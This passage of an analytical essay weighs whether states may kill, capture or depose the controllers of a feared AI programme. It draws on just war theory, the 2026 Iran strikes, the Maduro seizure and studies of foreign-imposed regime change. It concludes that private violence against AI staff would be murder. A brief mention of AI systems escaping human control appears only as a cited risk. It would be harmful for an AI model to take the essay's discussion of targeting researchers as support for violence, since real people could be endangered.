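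The exception also depends on somebody deciding which states are rogues. Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, recalls that the Bush administration's main claims against Iraq in 2003 were that it had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought an aggressive war and talked belligerently about the United States. Critics noticed that all three were also true of the United States, which talked belligerently about Iraq. Luban's criteria are stricter, but governments would still apply them to their enemies and not to themselves.

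Removing a government needs more justification than a limited use of force. In a talk on his book *Arguing About War* (2006), Walzer argues that regime change can't be a just cause by itself, because states may use military force only in response to the evil that people do, not the evil they are capable of doing. It can follow from a war with another just cause. The Allies fought Germany because of its aggression and then removed the Nazis. An outside army in Rwanda in 1994 would have had to overthrow the government to stop the massacre. But states may not attack an authoritarian government that could commit mass murder but isn't doing so. By this reasoning, the hope of getting a more sensible ruler never justifies removing the present one, so the just cause has to come from the AI programme itself.

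Walzer opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but in *So, is this a just war?* he also called Saddam's resistance unjust, because Saddam was defending a regime without moral legitimacy and not his country. The Christian Century, an American magazine, objected that this could lead to wars of regime change, and that the distinction appears nowhere in Walzer's earlier book. The magazine is wrong about the book, since a footnote in the 1977 text already allows that a violent government imposed on its people may forfeit its right to self-defence. Its concern about regime change is a fair warning about how others might use the idea. But a ruler's lack of a right to resist doesn't give anyone else a right to attack him, and Walzer thought both sides were in the wrong.

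### Whom a state may kill

Even if the cause is just, the attacker has to ask whether the particular people it means to kill have lost their protection against attack. McMahan thinks that people lose it only through something they have done. In his terms, a person is *liable* to attack if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, and killing him to prevent the harm then doesn't wrong him if it is necessary and proportionate.

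Being dangerous doesn't by itself make it just to harm a person. McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. Locking the boy up might be permissible to protect others, but it would be an injustice to him, since he has done nothing wrong, and society would owe him compensation.

McMahan describes three kinds of case in which someone does become liable before any attack.

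1. The person has already committed an offence that makes a later attack more likely. McMahan's international example is hypothetical. If Iraq had really held banned weapons in 2003, in breach of the 1991 ceasefire, the breach might have helped to justify preventive action.
2. The person has begun to carry out a plan. McMahan thinks that Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 comes close to this. An official Baghdad newspaper had said that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and once it was running, Israel could not have bombed it without a catastrophic release of radioactive material.
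3. The person has only formed an intention to kill. McMahan accepts that this can be enough, although the law and mainstream just war theory require an act. In practice, he says, the evidence is almost never good enough, because nobody has an "intentionometer".

McMahan's central worry about preventive war is that it kills the wrong people. The soldiers who would die may know nothing of their leaders' plans, and some will have left the army before those plans are carried out. Removing the controllers would seem to avoid this problem, since it targets the planners, who bear most of the responsibility, but McMahan dismisses the option in two sentences. He says that leaders are usually not feasible targets, and that attacking them would probably be counterproductive and would weaken a useful convention against political assassination. This prediction is empirical, and he offers no evidence for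 it. If he is wrong, his theory justifies killing leaders more easily than fighting a war.

For AI, much depends on what the controllers intend. A minister who orders a system built for a planned attack falls under the second kind of case. It is much harder to establish the liability of a chief executive who breaks no law and sincerely believes that his system is safe. He may be responsible for putting others at risk, perhaps recklessly, but McMahan holds that liability comes in degrees, and that the proportionality test becomes stricter the less responsible someone is. The engineers who work for him would usually be less responsible still, and his family and bystanders would not be responsible at all. The case for killing is therefore weakest when the feared harm is an accident. McMahan's best real example is a raid on a building, which left Saddam in power and, by McMahan's account, killed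 nobody.

### The argument from catastrophic stakes

McMahan allows one exception, which is that a state might be permitted to kill people who are not liable if the consequences of holding back, considered impartially, would be disastrous. People who expect AI to cause such a disaster can argue that the seriousness of a threat is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so even a small probability of an enormous harm is very serious. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, far more than most removals would kill. They can add that humanity could not learn from its own extinction and do better next time.

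The argument's premises are reasonable. McMahan agrees that the expected harm from a distant threat can exceed that from an attack in progress. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the decision to use force against rogue states and conclude that, under certain conditions, it may be right to widen the exception for self-defence. We therefore can't dismiss the argument just because the threat isn't imminent. Stronger objections are that the alarm may be false, that rivals could reason in the same way, and that there may be alternatives to removal.

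False alarms are common when the danger is rare. Suppose 2,000 programmes are under suspicion, and 20 of them would really cause a catastrophe. An intelligence service correctly identifies 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and are better than any real service would achieve. The service will condemn 18 dangerous programmes and 99 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of the removals will be mistakes. A defender of the argument can answer that preventing 18 catastrophes is worth 99 mistakes, and the numbers would support her if removal reliably worked and did little other harm. But most of the people killed would have posed no threat of the kind feared. She could no longer describe the policy as defence against the guilty, and would have to justify it as the deliberate sacrifice of innocent people.

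Real forecasts about states are also less reliable than that, because many officials with conflicting aims shape what a government does. McMahan suggests that anyone who trusts such forecasts check how many of those in last month's newspapers came true.

Rival governments could use the same argument. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. According to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, the political scientist Michael Doyle replied that such reasoning could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons, and could lead to wars between India and Pakistan or China and Taiwan if everyone accepted it today. A rule that requires only a 1 per cent chance of disaster is far more permissive than the one Bush claimed.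 Officials in Beijing and Washington could easily estimate that the other country's AI programme carries that much risk, and the rule would then make each government's leaders legitimate targets for the other.

A licence to remove rival controllers makes the world more dangerous, and any justification for removal has to weigh that danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts both preventive war and AI systems escaping human control among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. It defines a catastrophic risk as a chance of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Such a licence might reduce the risk of AI escaping human control while increasing the risk of preventive war.

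Small probabilities also count against removal. If a 1 per cent chance that a programme ends in extinction is a reason to kill its leaders, then a 1 per cent chance that killing them starts a nuclear war, or makes the programme more dangerous under a successor, is a reason to leave them alone. The attacker has to know which probability is larger and by how much, and nobody can currently estimate either well enough. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because it holds even if everything the argument assumes about the stakes is true.

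The necessity test requires comparing removal with lesser means. High stakes increase the value of anything that reduces the risk, including inspections, export controls and agreements. Walzer's example is the containment of Iraq from 1991 to 2003, which combined an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones, and prevented Saddam from rebuilding his weapons. Walzer thinks that states may use such "force short of war" preventively, under more permissive rules than those for war, because it doesn't have war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He admits that containment was politically weak because the United States ended up doing almost all the work, and some politicians in a country that contains an enemy alone will sooner or later want a quicker solution.

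Walzer's permission for force short of war depends on the risks, so it may not cover a single assassination. An assassination involves fewer soldiers than an invasion, but killing the leader of a nuclear-armed state could have consequences as bad as those of any invasion. For AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Killing the controllers cannot be necessary if their government is willing to dismiss, sue or arrest them.

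Necessity doesn't require a state to try every alternative first, however long that takes. Walzer sets no fixed period for diplomacy, and in 1967 Israel faced a deadline because it could keep its reservists mobilised for only a limited time. If Barnett is right that preventing a dangerous training run is much easier than containing the resulting model, states may face deadlines with AI too. A government that relies on such a deadline should have to show that the deadline is real and that removal would stop the work before it passes. High stakes can justify acting early and without proof, but the government still needs evidence that this particular programme is dangerous under its current controllers and that removing them would help.

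### Why the successor belongs inside the tests

A removal succeeds only if it halts the programme. Even if a missile kills the minister it was aimed at, a halt depends largely on whoever replaces him. A government with no idea who will take over, or what that person will do, can't honestly claim a reasonable chance of success.

The successor also affects both sides of the proportionality test. Removal achieves its main benefit only if the successor stops the programme or somebody else can. The harms include any disorder that follows, such as a civil war or the loss of dangerous materials to unknown groups. A government that counts only the deaths from the strike leaves out harms it could have foreseen.

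Just war theory also imposes obligations after the fighting. Brian Orend and Gary Bass, among others, have developed this part of the theory, called *jus post bellum*, or justice after war. Walzer argues that whoever overthrew the government in Rwanda would have acquired some responsibility for creating a new one, which they could have shared with local parties and international agencies but could not justly have abandoned. Luban similarly holds that an invasion meant to rescue people is justified only if the invader then puts in enough effort and money to rebuild the country.

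If this duty to rebuild exists, an attacker can foresee it, and has a reason not to attack if it doesn't intend to fulfil it. In the case of a weapons programme, the duty plausibly includes securing whatever the old government was guarding. A state that kills a leader in an air strike may leave a working government in place, and then owes less rebuilding than an occupier does. But if that government collapses, the attacker has a duty to rebuild without anyone on the ground to do it.

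Some people think that this gives the aftermath too much weight. In a reply to Downes in Boston Review, a supporter of American power agrees that after removing a regime, the United States owes the country's people a sincere attempt to build something better. But he thinks the difficulty of doing so has little bearing on the earlier question of whether the regime's conduct is tolerable. He argues that critics can't examine only the cases in which the United States intervened. They also have to look at the cases in which it held back, and show that leaving a regime in place is better than removing it.

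The duty to rescue is the best ground for the view that removal can be justified without a plan for what follows. If soldiers can stop a massacre today, it would be gravely wrong to refuse because nobody has a plan for next year's elections. Uncertainty about the future does not usually outweigh the certain deaths of people one could save.

The reply is right that inaction needs the same scrutiny as action, but its comparison with rescue fits a weapons programme badly. Soldiers who stand between killers and their victims save lives whoever governs afterwards. Killing the head of a programme rescues people only if his successor chooses to halt it, because the laboratories are still there and could reopen the next morning. The duty to rescue would have more force if the threat depended on one person, for instance if only he could order an imminent attack and no deputy could take his place.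 An unfinished AI project with thousands of staff is unlikely to be like that.

### Who may decide

In the arguments so far, the government considering removal decides for itself whether removal is justified. Doyle and two other scholars, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, try to address this problem.

Doyle wants states to go through the United Nations first and to act alone only in rare circumstances, according to the summary of his book in Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008). He proposes four standards for judging a threat that isn't imminent. *Lethality* is the expected harm to lives and goods, and *likelihood* is the chance of an attack. *Legitimacy* covers traditional just war questions such as necessity and proportionality. *Legality* concerns how lawful the threatening conduct and the response would be. Separating the standards keeps a government from hiding a weak case on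 one behind a strong case on another. With AI, lethality could be extremely high while experts' estimates of likelihood differed by a factor of a hundred, and officials would have to admit this.

In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan agrees with nearly all of Doyle's view but thinks it largely overlooks an important moral constraint, which appears only faintly in Doyle's reference to a "responsible party". The objection fits McMahan's own theory. A threat can be lethal and likely even if the people who would be attacked are not responsible for it.

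Buchanan and Keohane concentrate on making governments answer for their claims. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they start from the premise that everyone's basic human rights count, whatever their nationality. They infer that preventive war is justifiable only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attack, while also avoiding the dangers of doing nothing. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

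1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body judge its conduct afterwards.
3. After the attack, that body examines whether what each side told the Council was accurate and whether the action was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, the state that attacked, or the states that opposed it, face sanctions.
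5. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own rules of accountability before and after.

The fourth step is unusual because it penalises governments that wrongly oppose action. Under most arrangements, a government that blocks a justified intervention faces no penalty.

Luban points out that once a preventive war has begun, nobody will ever know whether the attack it was meant to prevent would have happened, which makes any later evaluation difficult. An impartial body could still check claims about existing facts, just as investigators in Iraq could establish that there was no large arsenal. After the removal of an AI programme's controllers, it could check whether the secret data centre existed and what its computers had been doing. It could not establish whether the finished system would have escaped, which might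 be the main point in dispute.

Secrecy is another problem. A state that intends to kill or capture someone can hardly announce this to the Security Council in advance, and presenting the evidence may expose its informants. The scheme therefore suits a slow confrontation, like the one over Iraq in 2002, better than an operation that depends on surprise. It would also be hard to impose sanctions on a great power, and China is unlikely to accept the verdict of a coalition of democracies. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2020) goes further and calls preventive war of this cosmopolitan kind a folly. The features that Buchanan and Keohane list as crucial don't cover who governs afterwards. A natural addition would be to require the attacker to say in advance who it expects to take over, how it will confirm that the programme has halted and what it will do if it hasn't, and to judge the attacker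 on those statements too.

None of these arguments justifies violence by a private person who fears an AI programme. Nobody has authorised him to decide who should die, and he answers to nobody before he acts. He lacks even a state's imperfect means of checking his information, and if everyone with a strong enough fear could act on it, the person most mistaken about the danger might well be the first to kill. He also can't secure a halt, since a company can replace an executive or a researcher within days, and he has no inspectors to check whether the work has stopped and no power to stop it if it hasn't. Walzer allows states to use force earlier than individuals partly because states, unlike individuals, have no police to call. McMahan says that someone who fears a future attack should turn to the police and the courts. In the exceptions he describes, a known individual threatens the life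 of the person who acts, and that person can't escape. One is an imaginary man about to be paralysed, whose enemy has sworn to kill him and whom the police refuse to believe. Another is a woman held captive by her violent husband. Nobody who fears a laboratory's research is in that position. Such a person can campaign, report what he knows to regulators and journalists, support legislation or go to court. Attacking the people who work there would be murder or attempted murder, and would do nothing to make the technology safer.

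## What international law permits

Most lawyers read international law as allowing first strikes in fewer cases than Luban or McMahan would. It starts from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bars states from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Killing a foreign ruler, seizing him and invading his country to depose him are all uses of force.

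The prohibition on the use of force governs what states do to each other. A government that closes a laboratory on its own territory under its own law doesn't break it, and neither do foreign troops who come at the invitation of a country's lawful government. An outside power that acts against the will of the government in office needs one of two exceptions.

The UN Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which is one exception to the general ban on its use. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the United States and China, which have the leading AI programmes. This exception is therefore of little use against the programmes that other governments have most reason to fear.

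The other exception is self-defence. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and other states may come to its aid (collective self-defence). They must report their actions to the Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Force must also be necessary and proportionate. According to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal based at New York University, force is necessary only if peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted.

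### Why an unfinished programme is not an imminent attack

The word "occurs" seems to require that the attack has started. The United States and some other governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that opposed this year's attack on Iran, argues that an attack can't meet that standard when it follows weeks of military build-up alongside three rounds of diplomacy. A government that had spent months watching an AI project and planning to kidnap its directors would also struggle to meet it.

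Building a weapon is also different from attacking with it. When the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, the United States argued that one state's capacity to destroy another doesn't justify force without evidence that it is planning to attack. *Legal Aspects of Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, published by IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, applies similar reasoning to the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, arguing that the mere possibility that a state will pursue nuclear weapons is not an imminent attack. Even the Bush administration, which claimed a right to act against distant threats, based its legal case for invading Iraq instead on the argument that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

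An AI project is usually further from an attack than a weapons reactor is, because a general-purpose model has many peaceful uses.

The best official statement of the case for a wider rule is the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by Reed Rubinstein, the department's Legal Adviser. He argues that a state can't rationally be required to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then defence would be futile. The last chance to act effectively may come before the enemy has the weapon. He concludes that a government judging imminence should consider how destructive the weapon is, how the hostile state has behaved, and whether there is likely to be another chance to stop it. Rubinstein cites principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012, although Bethlehem was writing about attacks by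 non-state groups, not governments.

If a government really faced its last chance, the *Caroline* formula would forbid it to act at the only moment when acting could help. Barnett's argument about training runs has the same structure. But governments can be wrong about which chance is the last. In June 2025 the Government of Israel told the Security Council that its attack had used the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Israel again argued that effective defence would soon have become impossible. Israel could reply that its first attack delayed Iran, which then rebuilt, but that would mean the 2025 window was not the last.

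Rubinstein's argument, like Luban's exception, assumes an enemy who intends to attack. It might cover a hostile government that was building an AI system as a weapon, but not a company whose product might escape.

### The legal case for attacking Iran

*The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) recounts that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with close to 900 strikes in twelve hours, killing Khamenei and much of the senior military command. Both governments invoked Article 51, but the American explanation changed over time.

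Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the United States was defending its forces, its allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. He listed hostile acts by Iran and its proxies going back to 1979, and argued that any assessment of imminence had to take them into account. Six weeks later, Rubinstein wrote that the United States was not relying on imminence. He mainly argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since June 2025 at the latest, so they didn't need a new justification for resuming it. Neither Waltz nor Rubinstein mentioned that the operation had killed Iran's supreme leader.

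Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* objects that Rubinstein has confused the law on how states fight with the law on whether they may resort to force. The law on how states fight applies as soon as an armed conflict exists, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to create one. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody thinks this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Donald Trump had also announced an "Official END" to the June war, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after it.

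These objections seem decisive against the argument from an ongoing conflict. If that argument were sound, a state that had once lawfully fought another could attack it again at any time until someone proved that the conflict was over.

Some lawyers defend the U.S. and Israeli strikes on Iran. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), published on a Duke University site, is one such defence, but it acknowledges that a "large segment" of academic international lawyers has reached the opposite conclusion. It also cites a report that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the airstrikes violated the Charter.

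Governments were divided. According to the Mail & Guardian, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said that international law doesn't permit anticipatory self-defence at all. That is a stricter view than the United States has ever held. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal, according to Just Security. On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking seven nearby states and did not mention the attack of 28 February. Khachatryan attributes that omission to the American veto, and warns against reading it as a finding that the attack was lawful.

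### When a leader is a lawful target

Both sides in a war must obey the law of armed conflict, even if one of them started the war illegally. Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, calls this one of the law's greatest assets, because enemies can accept the same limits without agreeing on who the aggressor is.

Under those limits, a leader's prominence and guilt are irrelevant. An attacker may target members of the armed forces at any time, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes three conditions for direct participation, all of which an act has to meet:

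1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
3. Its specific purpose is to cause that harm, in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* concludes that Khamenei was probably a lawful target, even though the war was illegal. Iran's constitution made him supreme commander, and he reportedly made operational decisions, such as ordering an attack on American forces in 2020. Its writers disagree about whether this made him a member of the armed forces or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, but they agree that his title alone would not have made him a lawful target, since the British monarch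 is also a commander-in-chief.

The timing is harder to justify. If killing a civilian leader is the first act of a war, there are no hostilities yet for him to take part in. Israel can say that it was already in a conflict with Iran. For the United States, the writers suggest arguing that Khamenei would almost certainly have been directing hostilities within minutes. They call this argument novel but not unreasonable, and point out that it would apply equally to a surprise attack on an American president.

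Israel also reportedly struck an office of the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that elects the supreme leader, on 3 March. An Israeli defence official said the aim was to prevent the assembly from choosing a successor. A Just Security article finds no basis for treating the election of a leader as direct participation in hostilities. An attacker that wants a more cooperative successor therefore can't lawfully kill civilians because of how they might vote.

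These permissions do not apply in peacetime, when killing another state's leader is a use of force that infringes that state's sovereignty and violates the leader's right to life.

American officials are also bound by Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. It bars anyone who works for or acts on behalf of the US government from engaging in assassination or conspiring to do so, and it bars the intelligence agencies from asking others to do what it forbids. But the order doesn't define assassination. W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, concluded in an influential 1989 memorandum that the term doesn't cover killing enemy combatants in wartime or killing in legitimate self-defence. If Parks was right and Khamenei was a lawful target, the order didn't bar Americans from helping to kill him. It would almost certainly bar them from killing a foreign AI executive in peacetime because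 of his research.

The order doesn't cover capturing a leader or overthrowing a government. It doesn't bind other countries, and a president can amend or revoke it. The broader taboo against assassination has also weakened, according to Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?*, which describes a gradual normalisation from the early 2000s through the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 to Khamenei's death.

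### The seizure of Maduro and the immunity of leaders

Capturing a leader instead of killing him raises the question of whether his captors may try him. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Two days later he pleaded not guilty and told the judge, "I am still president," according to Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial*.

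The courts of one country may not try another's head of state, head of government or foreign minister while that person is in office. The International Court of Justice affirmed this personal immunity in the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002. Former and lower-ranking officials have a narrower immunity, which covers only what they did in an official capacity. The chief executive of a private AI company would ordinarily have neither immunity.

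Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* argues that Maduro has neither head-of-state immunity, because the United States doesn't recognise him as head of state, nor immunity for official acts, because drug trafficking isn't one. US courts set a precedent when they refused immunity to Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American forces captured in 1990, partly because the US government had never recognised him.

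EJIL: Talk!'s *Which Immunity for Nicolás Maduro?* replies that Maduro held the protected offices under Venezuela's constitution and that no recognised exception fits his case. Justice in Conflict's *To Prosecute or Not to Prosecute* (2026) notes that Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, still called him the "only president" after her own swearing-in. The argument that Maduro lacks immunity because he was not recognised as president may well succeed before an American judge. It is weaker as international law, because any state that captured a leader could remove his immunity by declining to recognise him.

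In Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026), the head of the institute's international law programme found no legal justification for the raid itself. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had approved the operation in advance, but commentators disagree about whether its opinion covered international law. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, describes the opinion as finding the raid consistent with both domestic and international law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) says the opinion explicitly avoided the international question.

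The opening of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), supports Bloomberg's reading, because it states the question as whether the president could lawfully order the operation "consistent with domestic law". Bertrand and Cohen of CNN, citing people who had read the opinion, reported its argument that international law doesn't constrain the president in law enforcement operations overseas. That argument concerns his powers under American law and doesn't make the raid lawful under international law. The office also advised that seizing Maduro this way wouldn't endanger his prosecution, so American officials had little reason to fear that an unlawful capture would prevent a trial.

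### Scientists, engineers and AI company staff

Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists and commanders in its June 2025 attack. A defence of these killings in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, argues that scientists at SPND, a research organisation under Iran's defence ministry, were taking a direct part in hostilities because they were using exceptional expertise to build nuclear weapons for use against Israel that could have decided the outcome of the conflict. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* argues instead that researchers on nuclear programmes remain civilians and that deliberately targeting them is a war crime.

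The dispute is mostly about whether a scientist's work causes harm directly enough. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* describes how the experts the ICRC consulted applied this test to ammunition. A civilian driver who delivers it to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from the factory to a port is not, and nor are the factory's workers, who only build up their side's capacity to do harm. The US Defense Department's manual has a looser test of causation, but it also protects workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting.

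A scientist designing a bomb that doesn't yet exist seems closer to the factory worker than to the driver at the front. The argument in JUSTICE depends on the scientists' importance, which isn't the same as direct causation. Völkerrechtsblog's reading therefore seems better, though the boundary isn't perfectly clear. Some of the ICRC's experts thought making improvised explosive devices counted as direct participation.

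The Office of Legal Counsel's Maduro opinion makes the far broader claim that civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". In American usage, war-sustaining objects are mainly those that earn money for the enemy's war effort, such as oil. Just Security points out that the office cited no authority for extending the idea to people, and that American practice contradicts it. Before bombing the oil tankers that funded Islamic State, US forces dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave. If the office were right, anyone working for a profitable AI company that helped finance a government at war might become a target, including people at American companies.

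Under the ordinary rules, an engineer who trains a general-purpose model is a civilian, even if an army later uses the model, and so is a chief executive who decides what the company will research. An engineer who uses a model during a war to select targets for a particular operation is probably taking a direct part in hostilities while doing so. A researcher who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target throughout the conflict.

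A data centre that supports military operations may be a lawful target too. The attacker must count the civilians inside when judging whether the attack is proportionate, and take feasible precautions to spare them. These rules apply only if an armed conflict already exists. In peacetime, no rule allows a state to kill any of these people because of their research.

### What an occupier may change

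An air strike or raid gives the attacker no legal authority over the programme that remains. The White House (2026) told Congress that it had used no ground forces in its February strikes on Iran. The legal power to close an Iranian laboratory therefore passed to Iran's next leaders, not to the United States.

An army that actually controls foreign territory gains authority there as an occupier. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires it to restore public order and safety and, unless "absolutely prevented", to respect the laws in force. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows the occupier to make rules essential for its own security, for orderly government and for carrying out the Convention, and to remove public officials from their posts. These powers would probably be enough to close a weapons laboratory and take away the state's military equipment. They don't entitle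 the occupier to annex the country or redesign its constitution, and it would need a good security reason to shut down a civilian AI company permanently. Its authority also ends at the edge of the territory it controls and doesn't cover a copy of the model weights on a server abroad.

The Security Council can add to an occupier's authority. In May 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, its Resolution 1483 recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and called on them to obey the Hague and Geneva rules. It also supported forming an Iraqi interim administration, which gave international backing to political changes that would have been hard to justify under occupation law alone. The resolution did not declare the invasion lawful. The Council reaffirmed that Iraq had to disarm and encouraged the occupiers to report on their disarmament work, but postponed a decision on the UN inspectors'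 role.

An attacker that doesn't occupy the country, or wants to leave it, may ask the successor to sign an agreement to halt the programme. Khachatryan, writing about the negotiations over the Strait of Hormuz, notes that under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force is void. A successor who signed under such pressure could later repudiate the agreement on that ground.

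Even a valid agreement wouldn't give outsiders a right to attack if the successor broke it. In July 2026 the United States bombed Iran and declared that a ceasefire had ended, after Iranian forces struck three tankers. Khachatryan argues that states should respond to a broken undertaking with measures short of force, and that using force after a breach is complete is an illegal reprisal. The Security Council could impose the halt itself, which would remove the need for a valid agreement, and authorise force against violations, but only if no permanent member vetoed it.

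## What usually follows when outsiders remove a government or leader

A successor who agrees to stop a dangerous programme can keep that promise only while in office, and only if there is still a state to carry out the orders. Statistical studies of governments overthrown by foreigners over the past two centuries give discouraging results on both points, although political scientists disagree about how much of the trouble the removals caused.

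### Civil war and short-lived successors

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) has the largest count of regime changes. Its statistics cover 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, according to Ray's review for PRIO, and its list of cases continues to 2011. Under the definition Downes used in earlier work with Jonathan Monten, quoted in *Article Review 26* (Peceny, 2014), a case qualifies only if the state stays formally independent. Invasions and foreign-backed coups, such as the one in Chile in 1973, can therefore count, but annexations can't.

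Downes found that regime change made civil war more likely and made leaders of the target state more likely to lose power violently. It didn't reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target.

In a 2011 essay, part of which appears in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, Downes reported that more than 40 per cent of states that went through a foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years, a risk of about 5 per cent a year. The figure means little without a comparison, because some of these countries were already unstable and might have had a civil war anyway.

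Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, reports in E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that regime change after a war between states made a civil war eight times more likely. He and Goran Peic found this by studying civil wars from 1920 to 2004. Their finding suggests that the danger goes well beyond what these countries would have faced anyway. However, the figure applies only after interstate wars, when fighting may already have wrecked the country, so we can't divide Downes's 40 per cent by eight to get the ordinary risk.

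Downes attributes part of the danger to the collapse of the old army. Overthrowing a government sometimes scatters thousands of armed men into the countryside, where they often fight the intervener. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, Pol Pot and many Khmer Rouge fighters escaped to the jungle near the borders and fought Heng Samrin, the ruler Vietnam had installed, for a decade. Reiter adds that war can destroy the infrastructure and ministries that a new government needs, and that rebels win support more easily when people have no clean water or electricity. He thinks dismissing Iraq's army and Baath Party officials made both problems worse.

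A scattered army is especially worrying if the old government had a weapons programme, because soldiers often guard the sites and may know where the materials are. Killing a leader does not necessarily break up the army, so this danger comes mainly from invasions and revolts.

Even if the army holds together, an imposed leader also has to satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs, and they usually want different things. In Guatemala, where the United States had backed a coup in 1954, a later American-supported president let the CIA train Cuban exiles for the Bay of Pigs invasion. This angered many of his officers and contributed to a rebellion in November 1960. The civil war that followed continued in one form or another for more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people.

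A leader who sides with the public may instead lose the foreign patron's support. Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila take power in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. He ordered Rwandan troops to leave the following year, and Rwanda backed a new rebellion against him. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, foreign-installed dictators are the most vulnerable because they often have little support at home and depend most on their patrons.

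If outsiders installed a successor to halt an AI programme, letting foreign inspectors into a prized laboratory would reassure them, but the successor's rivals at home could call it a surrender. If the successor then lost power, the next government might not keep the promise to halt. Downes and Monten, in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, point out that Carlos Castillo Armas, who took power in the Guatemalan coup, and the Shah of Iran, whom a coup strengthened in 1953, both eventually lost power violently. Outsiders would therefore need an arrangement that also bound later governments.

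Replacing only the leader is the most common type of regime change, the most likely to fail and the most likely to lead to civil war, according to a Responsible Statecraft (2021) review of Downes's book. A leader installed by foreigners often has no broad following and rules through institutions that others built. The country still has the same enemies and powerful factions. If the intervener also builds institutions, such as a working electoral system, the new government has some way to win support and settle disputes without the intervener's help.

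Some of the difference may come from where states choose to build institutions. They are more likely to try where they have plenty of troops and expect to succeed, so the countries that received new institutions may have had better prospects from the start.

### Relations with the country that intervened

Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change damages relations between the intervening government and the target country more often than it improves them. A government willing to tolerate disorder in the target country for the sake of better relations may therefore not get them.

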